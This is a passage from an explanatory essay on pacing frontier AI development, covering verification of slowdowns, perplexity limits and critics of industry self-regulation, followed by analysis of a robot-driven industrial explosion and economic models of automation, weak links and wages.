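An international slowdown is the hardest of these to verify. Anthropic writes that several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a slowdown, what ends it and who settles disputes. Countries took decades to develop ways to verify arms treaties. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose equipment.

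Verification matters because laboratories face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

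The outcome can change if racing is dangerous enough to hurt even the winner. If the lone racer gets only 2 points instead of 4, each laboratory prefers to slow down as long as the other does too. Reliable checks would then be enough to sustain an agreement, whereas in the first case the laboratories would also need penalties. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which fits the second case.

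Evaluators inside the company could check whether it is observing a waiting period by looking at which models its researchers use and for what. METR's weeks at Anthropic show that such access is possible, although Anthropic could decide what METR published. The rule would need to define "help" precisely, because a researcher could ask the new model for advice and then type the code by hand. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require standard reports on how companies decide to use new models internally, where those models affect important research decisions, and what incidents occur.

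OpenAI favours basing capability limits on perplexity. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had suggested this measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

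An inspector with access to a model could easily measure its perplexity, provided the model had not seen the test text before. But Anthropic's Kaplan objects that perplexity doesn't reflect much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thinks a limit on it would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at its work without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A model could then become far more capable without its perplexity falling below the allowed minimum.

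Limits on particular models can also shift effort elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because of concerns about the model's hacking ability. Over the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59 per cent in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. OpenAI concludes that any discussion of pacing should also cover how freed computing power is used.

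### Objections to slowing down, and to who proposes it

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its largest companies shape regulation for their own benefit. The charge has some basis, because audits and resident evaluators would cost Anthropic a smaller share of its revenue than they would cost a new competitor. However, Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says companies that obey the new rules should still be open to lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be more likely to oppose both stricter state laws and exposure to lawsuits.

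Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signatories he knows are sincere. This answers the accusation that they are hyping their products, but sincere people can still propose rules that favour large companies.

Other critics want stronger rules, set by someone outside the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is driving a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in having competitors copy them while everyone races towards superintelligence. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but his company has adopted 14, which supports both critics. The Straits Times sees the gap as a sign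 of pressure from investors and competitors.

When Anthropic wrote in June about the option of a pause, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed or paused some training, but these interruptions were short and voluntary, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if a long delay meant losing its lead.

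Experts also disagree about how urgent the problem is. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that developers have used older models to help build new ones for years, and that attempts to have models improve AI on their own have brought only minor gains. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replies that companies are now much closer to larger leaps, and calls full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

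Slowing down has a drawback even if it works as intended. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. A 90-day wait at each of 20 hand-overs could postpone the most advanced models by almost five years, and any cures that depended on them would also come later.

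## The prospect of robots building robots

A superintelligence with the right aims would still be software running in a data centre. It could design a cheaper house or plan a harvest, but it would need to control machines to pour the concrete or bring in the crop. Replacing people in this kind of work would take a great many machines, since the world has about 3.5 billion workers. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that the number of such machines could grow very quickly because robots could make more robots. They describe the paper, written for Forethought, as a rough research note.

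Controlling the machines may be the easier part. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would understand movement and space well enough to operate a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s and later began using them for surgery, so hardware can do skilled work when it is controlled well. However, a surgical robot works in a prepared room with trained staff, so it is weaker evidence that a cheap robot could fix the plumbing in an old house.

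### From directing workers to replacing them

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages, starting with AI directing human workers. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could follow each person's work, give advice in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing average workers up to the level of the best would double output, running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it, and people who had lost desk jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round down to 10.

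The estimate is generous. Top firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers and own better machines, so the factors overlap. Also, twice as many bricklayers can't build twice as many houses with the same supply of bricks. This stage would not end the need for human work, since people would still be useful, mainly for physical labour.

In the next stage, robots gradually take over physical work until they can do all of it, including making more robots. A network of mines, power stations and factories would copy itself as a whole, without any single robot copying itself. Many early robots would probably be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits human bodies, but later ones could have whatever shape worked best.

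The last stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build almost anything physics allows. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to be faster because small things generally take less time to build, and some bacteria can double in hours. This stage is the most speculative, but robots would be doing all physical work before it began.

They expect the industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly than an explosion in AI software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

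### How long a doubling takes

The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years, with people doing much of the work. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if robots built robots, their number could double in about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

One way to estimate how fast factories could build more factories is to compare the value of what they produce with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using physical capital worth $5.4 trillion. If they made only factories and machines, that capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut the doubling time to a year or less. But much of the $2.6 trillion was food, medicine and other goods that cannot make anything, and the calculation leaves out the mines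 and power stations that factories depend on.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because making so many robots would require new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They give this method less weight, and their appendix ends with a vaguer estimate of "a few years".

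Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) is a more careful test. It uses US government tables of what 398 industries buy from each other, along with data on the equipment each industry needs. For example, making steel requires ore, coal and electricity, and building a factory requires machinery and concrete. Binder uses these figures to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if robots and computers replaced all workers and the economy reinvested everything it made. Output would double every 1.2 years if plants ran as hard as they could in an emergency, or every nine months if they never stopped. If people consumed part of the output, the doubling times would be about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

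The result depends little on the price of robots, which would be only a small part of the equipment such an economy needed. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would double in just over two years at today's rate of plant use, before allowing for consumption, depletion or building time.

These speeds assume an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metal and energy. The American economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so it would have to change first. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how long that would take, using energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. If half of output went into investment and new capital took six months to start working, energy production would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3.

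Binder's calculations assume AI has already automated all the work, so they can't show that it will. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### Twelve doublings

Suppose the world has one million robots, each able to do one person's work. Matching the roughly 3.5 billion human workers would take 3,500 times as many robots. Twelve doublings would be slightly more than enough, since they would multiply the number of robots by 4,096.

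| Doubling time | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| 6 years (the most recent doubling) | 72 years |
| 2 years | 24 years |
| 1 year (Davidson and Hadshar's estimate) | 12 years |
| 6 months | 6 years |
| 6 weeks | 17 months |

Most of the robots appear near the end. After six doublings there are 64 million, equal to less than 2 per cent of the human workforce. If each doubling takes a year, an observer halfway through the 12 years might conclude that robots had hardly mattered.

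The starting assumptions change the total by a few doublings. A robot that worked around the clock could do the work of about four people, so ten doublings would be enough. Starting from 100,000 robots instead of a million would add three or four.

Growth could also speed up as robots multiply. In many industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time total production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar use such patterns to estimate that the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings in their number. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, the 12 doublings would take about five and a half years. They say they have no trustworthy data for robots, so this estimate relies on data from industries such as chemicals and energy.

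Robots that replaced every worker at today's level of output would be enough to end the need for human work, even without further growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least three to four doublings, and could happen within a decade or so of full automation. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first because investors would compete for machinery and builders. More people could plausibly work in factories while the boom lasted.

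### What robots could do in late 2026

Few general-purpose robots exist to start the process. By May 2025, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Even that figure overstates the number of general-purpose robots, since more than half were "social-interaction & companion" robots. *Part 2* cites an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

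Price is less of an obstacle, though a low price helps only if the robot can do the work. Davidson and Hadshar put the cost of a humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to price a full-sized one at $20,000.

Test results vary widely by task. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's figures for its July 2026 model, running on a humanoid called Apollo. The robot picked things up from a shelf in 76 per cent of attempts, but from the floor in only 46 per cent. It could unscrew a light bulb 92 per cent of the time and screw one in 36 per cent of the time. It tied a rubbish bag in 44 per cent of attempts.

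In November Google DeepMind released the next version, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable model of this kind. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box, and reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the task. Even if the light-bulb score doubled from its July level, the robot would still fail at that task more than a quarter of the time.

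The same model was tested on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the line was moving.

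According to Binder, general-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other systems, trained on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, can fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes.

None of this shows that robots can make robots. The Mercedes-Benz trial covered one step in a factory where people had designed the line and organised the supply of parts. A self-sufficient robot industry would also have to repair its machines, build new factories and deal with any problems at its mines.

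### Energy

Binder assumes each robot draws about one kilowatt, so 3.5 billion would use 3.5 terawatts, roughly as much electricity as the world now generates. If they worked around the clock, a quarter as many robots would be enough, but the new factories and smelters would also need power.

Physics allows far more than this. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots as energy-efficient as the human body, or 10 trillion robots that use one kilowatt each. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy uses today.

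The more immediate problem is how fast anyone can build power stations. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains that an energy source's growth is limited by how quickly it repays the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it repays that energy in ten days. Even if all the output went into making more panels, their number would take at least about a week to double. If repayment took a year, doubling would take at least about eight months.

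Oil would run short first. *Part 1* estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran on solar, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double, according to Binder. That is still far faster than any large economy has grown, so energy limits are more likely to slow growth than to stop it.

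### Minerals

Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. The argument is weaker for an economy that doubles every year or two, since past economies had decades to adjust.

Copper miners dug ore with about 2 per cent copper in 1900, and today's ore has about 0.5 per cent. Because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, *Part 1* assumes that doubling the world's equipment means mining about as much again as people have mined in all of history. The ore would then contain about 0.37 per cent copper. If the economy grew to ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15 per cent, and mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment for each tonne of copper as they do today.

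In rock that contains less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary minerals instead of separate grains of ore, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from ore. Long before miners had to use such rock, manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium, which is abundant. An aluminium cable that carries the same current as a copper one has about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area but half the weight.

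Mining is also only about 1 per cent of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. *Part 1* finds that realistic increases in the cost of mining metals reduce the economy's annual growth rate by about 2 percentage points, from nearly 80 per cent. This answer is convincing for the first few doublings of the economy, which are all that ending the need for work would require.

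### Machine tools and construction time

Robots need gears, motors and bearings, and the machines that make these parts come from other factories. Binder accepts that machine tools would be in short supply at the start. In the model, production of machinery doubles within months, because the economy could devote far more to it than it does today.

Wartime production is the best precedent for a rapid expansion of robot manufacturing. American factories built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, almost three doublings in four years. Car makers stopped making cars for the public and turned to aircraft, tanks and engines. Davidson and Hadshar note that in peacetime, production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years.

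But these industries grew so quickly by taking workers, steel and machines from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy can't do. *Part 2* finds that converting or dismantling existing buildings and equipment would bring the first doubling of energy production forward by a few months at most. Most of this stock is either in use for things people need or, like housing, of little use for building factories.

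The model could also fail to show a shortage of one crucial item, because *Part 2* sorts the economy into just 71 industries. In a discussion below *Part 1*, Binder says a bottleneck in advanced chips could be hidden inside a larger industry, although he doubts it would matter. A shortage of highly specialised machine tools could be hidden in the same way.

Construction takes time even when every part is available. Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days, and *Part 1* suggests that robots working day and night might need three to six months. If half of output is invested, increasing the average wait for new capital from six months to a year would delay the first doubling of energy production from 4.3 years to 5.8.

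Davidson and Hadshar use examples from biology to support much shorter doubling times. In ideal conditions, two fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days, and rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses a case for weekly doublings. Living things show that complicated, self-moving machines can copy themselves quickly.

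However, a fruit fly grows by eating fruit, which already contains the sugars and proteins it needs. A robot industry has to start from ore and sand and make thousands of different materials. Useful robots would also have to build more than copies of themselves, including electrical transformers and tractors. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that flies may be too limited for the comparison. Their most optimistic extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is too short to take literally. It shows that the cost patterns of today's industries are a poor guide to such extreme growth.

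### Reliability

A success rate of 96 per cent means one failure in 25 attempts. If that rate applies to each bracket and a robot handles one a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. In *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, O’Shei (2026) argues that the number of skills a robot has matters less to factories than whether it can complete thousands of cycles without an error that needs a person to step in. A robot could fail only about once in 9,500 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 cycles in a row.

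Robots don't have to get everything right first time. If each attempt has an independent 96 per cent chance of success, a robot that detects its failures and can try twice more would fail completely only about once in 15,600 cycles. But some failures would repeat, because a robot that couldn't see a bracket properly would probably miss it every time. A moving production line also might not leave time for another attempt.

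People could also handle the difficult cases. Binder argues that if robots did 19 out of 20 tasks, the workers they freed could all move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That exceeds the tenfold growth that Binder thinks a wealthy world requires. However, the economy would still need human work after that growth, and the workers would need the right skills. This arrangement would also be much harder if the remaining task, such as clearing a jam within seconds, came up at every station in every factory.

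### Permits and public resistance

None of these growth rates account for permits, lawsuits or opposition from voters. An economy that doubled every year or two would need new mines, power lines and factories on a scale that few communities have ever accepted. American developers have already cancelled data-centre projects worth billions of dollars, partly because of local opposition, even though data centres are quieter than copper mines.

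Binder replies that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but that stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, its neighbours would collect the profits, and if one country held back, another could soon have a far larger industrial base. If production doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Forethought's researchers suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage at this stage, perhaps because they can override local objections more easily.

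This argument is strongest for large countries with their own minerals and energy. A small state that welcomed robots would still have to import most of its materials, and other countries could refuse to trade with it. Some countries have also turned down nuclear power for decades while their neighbours used it, although its rewards were much smaller than those Binder expects from robots.

People might also decide that they had enough. One commenter on *Part 1* asked who would buy a new car every other day. Others replied that governments could use endless production for an arms race, or to remake the world to suit an ideology. Demand of this kind could keep production growing after everyone had food and housing, but it could also drive the growth of a robot industry that provided neither.

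## Charles Jones's weak-link model and the need for human labour

Binder's estimate that production could grow 20-fold if robots did 19 out of 20 tasks is a simple case of a model that growth economists have used since 2017. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation. In their model, output depends on many tasks that machines gradually take over from people. The tasks can't easily replace one another. A hospital with unlimited X-rays but no nurses can't treat many patients. Nursing would then be a weak link, a task that must be done for output to grow and that stays slow or costly when other tasks are automated.

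Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and co-author of the 2017 paper, has since applied the idea to AI in more detail. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide what to calculate. American income per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long.

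Most of the money also goes to the weak links. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries that improve quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy because their products become so cheap. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones says the same has happened to computers. Although they are everywhere, their share of American GDP has fallen from about 3 per cent to 2 per cent in 25 years.

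### Automating nine tasks out of ten

How much a weak link limits output depends on how easily other tasks can replace it, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and σ is one half. The constant-elasticity formula from the dispute over computing power then becomes

*Y* = 10 ÷ (1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + … + 1/*X*₁₀)

where *Y* is output and each *X* is the amount of one task that gets done. If every *X* is 1, output is also 1. If AI makes nine of the tasks free and unlimited, nine of the fractions fall to zero and output rises to 10. It works like a journey with ten equal stretches. If nine of them become instantaneous, the journey still takes a tenth of the original time.

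The tenfold figure assumes that the people who used to do the other nine tasks do nothing else. If they all move to the last task, ten times as many people do it, *X*₁₀ rises to 10 and output rises to 100. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give general formulas that cover both cases, and they prefer a lower elasticity of 0.3:

| Share of tasks free and unlimited | Output if σ = 0.5 and displaced workers stay idle | Output if σ = 0.5 and they move | Output if σ = 0.3 and they stay idle | Output if σ = 0.3 and they move |
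|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Weak links therefore limit growth much more than they preserve the need for mass employment. With nine tasks automated, nine people in ten could stop working and the economy would still produce 2.7 to 10 times as much as before. Maintaining the original output would take only 1 to 4 per cent of the original labour, but that labour would still be essential.

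If AI also automates the last task, the limit disappears and output depends only on machines and materials. But if, say, 5 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that rate is 0.5 per cent a year. Their examples of work likely to stay human for at least several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

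Partial automation has surprisingly small effects in this model. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than 20 per cent if σ is 0.3. Both figures exclude anything displaced workers might produce in other jobs. The second is also very sensitive to σ, since output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

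AI research may have weaker bottlenecks than the economy as a whole. Tadepalli models research in the same way, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. At that value, automating 90 per cent of research tasks could raise research output up to about 370-fold, compared with 27-fold for the economy if σ is 0.3.

### How long the last links might hold

Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly the weak links might disappear by measuring how quickly they disappeared in the past. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, so most of the benefit of automation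 came from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster.

Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". If automation proceeded at half the speed ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be on the old trend. If the whole economy instead starts to improve like the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always require people.

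Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, takes the cautious side, arguing that AI will not create more land or natural resources and that organisations and politics can also be weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

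Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that each new idea in the Jones and Tonetti model helps with all tasks at once, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks. Coey adds that the model has no feedback loop specific to AI and no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population.

When nine tasks out of ten are free, all spending goes to the tenth, so anyone who automates that bottleneck could become extremely rich. This is a strong incentive, but it doesn't guarantee a solution. Nursing and construction have been expensive for decades, even though inventors have had good reason to automate them. Digital workers would help only with tasks that AI can already do, and a weak link is a task that AI can't yet do cheaply.

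### When wages rise and when they collapse

In the example with nine free tasks, workers would earn all the income, because things in unlimited supply have no price. A weak link that AI can never remove would be very good for wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also assume that tasks can't easily replace one another, but they find that wages can collapse while people are still needed, because machines in their model are scarce.

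They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and AI takes over the simplest first. Initially this raises wages, because the remaining workers are the scarce input and each supports more machine production. But displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Eventually those tasks have as many workers as they can use, and some people have to compete directly with machines. From then on, everyone earns what a machine earns for the same work.

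This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

*K* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

where *K* is the number of machines and *L* the number of workers, in units that do equal amounts of work. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 machines for each worker, which puts the threshold at 82 per cent of tasks. Beyond it, the wage in their model is 0.5, down from 1.4 at the start, a fall of almost two thirds. Building more machines raises the threshold. With nine per worker it would be 90 per cent.

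Wages therefore depend on a race between automating tasks and building machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| AI automates about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise along with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
| AI automates everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
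| AI automates everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| AI automates many tasks quickly, then slows down | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After the collapse in the 20-year scenario, output grows by 18 per cent a year, so society becomes much richer, but a typical worker's pay stagnates. The last scenario is a particular concern if software improves much faster than anyone can build factories and robots. AI might take over office work in a few years, and displaced workers would need other work before the economy had enough machines to make their labour scarce again.

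Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for workers. When Korinek and Suh give minerals or some other fixed input a tenth of the weight in production, wages peak after about 10 years even in the slowest scenario. After about 25 years labour is no longer scarce, even though AI never automates every task. They also find that slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but would mean forgoing a growing share of output.

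### Comparative advantage and a wage to live on

One common reason to expect that people will always have paid work is comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century. Even if AI is better at everything, it can't do everything at once. Suppose a computer can draft 100 contracts or look after 10 patients in a day, and a person can draft one contract or look after one patient. In the time the computer takes to look after one patient, it could draft 10 contracts. A person who looks after that patient frees the computer to draft them, so a hospital could pay the person up to the value of 10 contracts a day.

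Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the argument through a familiar comparison in which AGI is to people as people are to ants. People might still be useful to an AGI because it always has something else to do with its time. They suggest that one might view Restrepo's model, in which wages stay above zero because computation is never free, as a formal version of this idea.

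However, Restrepo rejects the stronger claim that AI would do some kinds of work and leave the rest to people. If computers kept multiplying while only people looked after patients, the economy would have ever more contracts but hardly any care. Computers would then move into care too, and a day's human work there would be worth exactly 10 contracts, or one dollar if contracts cost 10 cents each. Comparative advantage determines which job a person should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover food and rent.

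Restrepo separately argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and carried on as before, they would produce as much as they used to. If the market paid them less than that, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently.

This argument assumes that human skill and computation are the only scarce inputs, but the zone would also need land, energy and tools, and would have to outbid data centres and robot factories for them. Korinek and Suh's model shows how much this could matter. Their starting wage of 1.4 depends on the machines people work with, and the wage of 0.5 after the collapse is exactly what people could produce without machines. Wages have a floor in both models, but that floor may be what a person can make without tractors or electricity. In a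 crowded country, that could easily be too little to live on, especially for those without land.

Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labour. This is true of people as a group, but someone who owns no land gets only the wage. If that wage is below subsistence, the person meets Korinek and Juelfs's test for economically redundant labour.

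A shortage of computing power might protect wages for a while. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can together perform about 10^21 operations per second, and that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. On those figures, the computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But AI may need far less computation than a brain, as Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of artificial researchers at a single company implies.

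If computing power limits the pace of the transition, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually as workers move between tasks. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut pay in one occupation while people in others temporarily earn much more. Total and average wages would not show which workers had lost income.

### Work that people want from people

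Some jobs might survive because customers care who does them. Jones points out that a phone can now beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, yet chess has never been more popular. He also says he would rather watch Lionel Messi play football than watch robots play it. He expects experiences that involve people, such as music and sport, to become more valuable. Korinek and Suh add that society may reserve some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers for people. If there are enough of these jobs, wages in their model can keep rising even after machines can do everything.

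Restrepo doubts that the human touch is so hard to replace. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. He asks who would still insist on a human, or would keep a sick child from better treatment because a machine provided it. In his model, a preference for people only means that a machine has to be better in other ways, which takes more computation.

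His argument works best for care, where most people care more about recovering than about what kind of carer they have. Even there, it depends on the patient. Someone with a broken leg may only want it to heal, while a lonely person in a nursing home may mainly want company and might feel cheated by an imitation. The argument hardly applies to sport, because being faster doesn't make a robot footballer better to watch than a human one.

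Public office and ministry are different again. A judge's decision counts because the law gives a particular person the authority to make it, and many believers would say that a priest's role also depends on authority. An AI might write better judgments, but that alone wouldn't give it the authority to send someone to prison. These jobs could therefore last as long as people want humans to do them, but voters could change their minds if human courts came to look slow and error-prone by comparison.

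Care employs far more people than the other three, so the uncertainty about care matters most for the number of jobs. Performance may offer few good jobs even if audiences insist on human performers, because millions can watch the same match. If all displaced workers tried to become carers or musicians, competition could push their pay down. Higher spending on human services would tend to raise pay, as people who paid almost nothing for manufactured goods would have more money left for concerts or private tuition.

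This does not mean that most people would have to work. Jones notes that people work less as they get richer, and he considers this good. A small share of the population could staff the courts, churches and football teams, and many of them might do the work for its own sake.

### The American labour market in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, low by historical standards, but HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) reports that hiring had stalled. Between May 2023 and October 2026, companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI, according to a Goldman Sachs count in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a labour force of roughly 170 million.

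Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, although many of those jobs will last only as long as the building boom. Nine in ten executives in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment.

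The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than falling sales. A company that stops replacing people who leave doesn't appear in the count.

These figures fit the view that AI will spread slowly. Jones says that electricity and computers took decades to affect GDP, partly because firms had to redesign their factories and reorganise work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that any lasting effect of language models would probably take years to show up in employment or productivity data.

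These findings also fit an early stage of very large change. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the first 75 years look the same whether or not AI eventually automates everything. The executives were describing a three-year period in which the models were mostly much weaker than those of late 2026, so their answers are weak evidence of what current models will do once firms have reorganised around them.

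Good pay in an occupation exposed to AI is weak evidence that the pay will last. In slides from February 2026, Jones recalls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating 75 per cent of a job's tasks can raise the value of the rest. If AI automates every task, as Jones expects for Uber drivers, pay falls. Pay in the same occupation could therefore rise while AI automates some of the tasks, then fall once it automates the rest.

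Unemployment may not be the right place to look for the first signs of a wage collapse. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone has a job even after wages collapse, because people accept whatever the market pays. Wages in the real economy fall more slowly than in the model, so a real collapse would probably cause some unemployment too. But the earliest sign might be falling pay in occupations where AI had just taken over the last few tasks, while the national unemployment rate was still close to 4 per cent.

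## Proposals for meeting basic needs without wages

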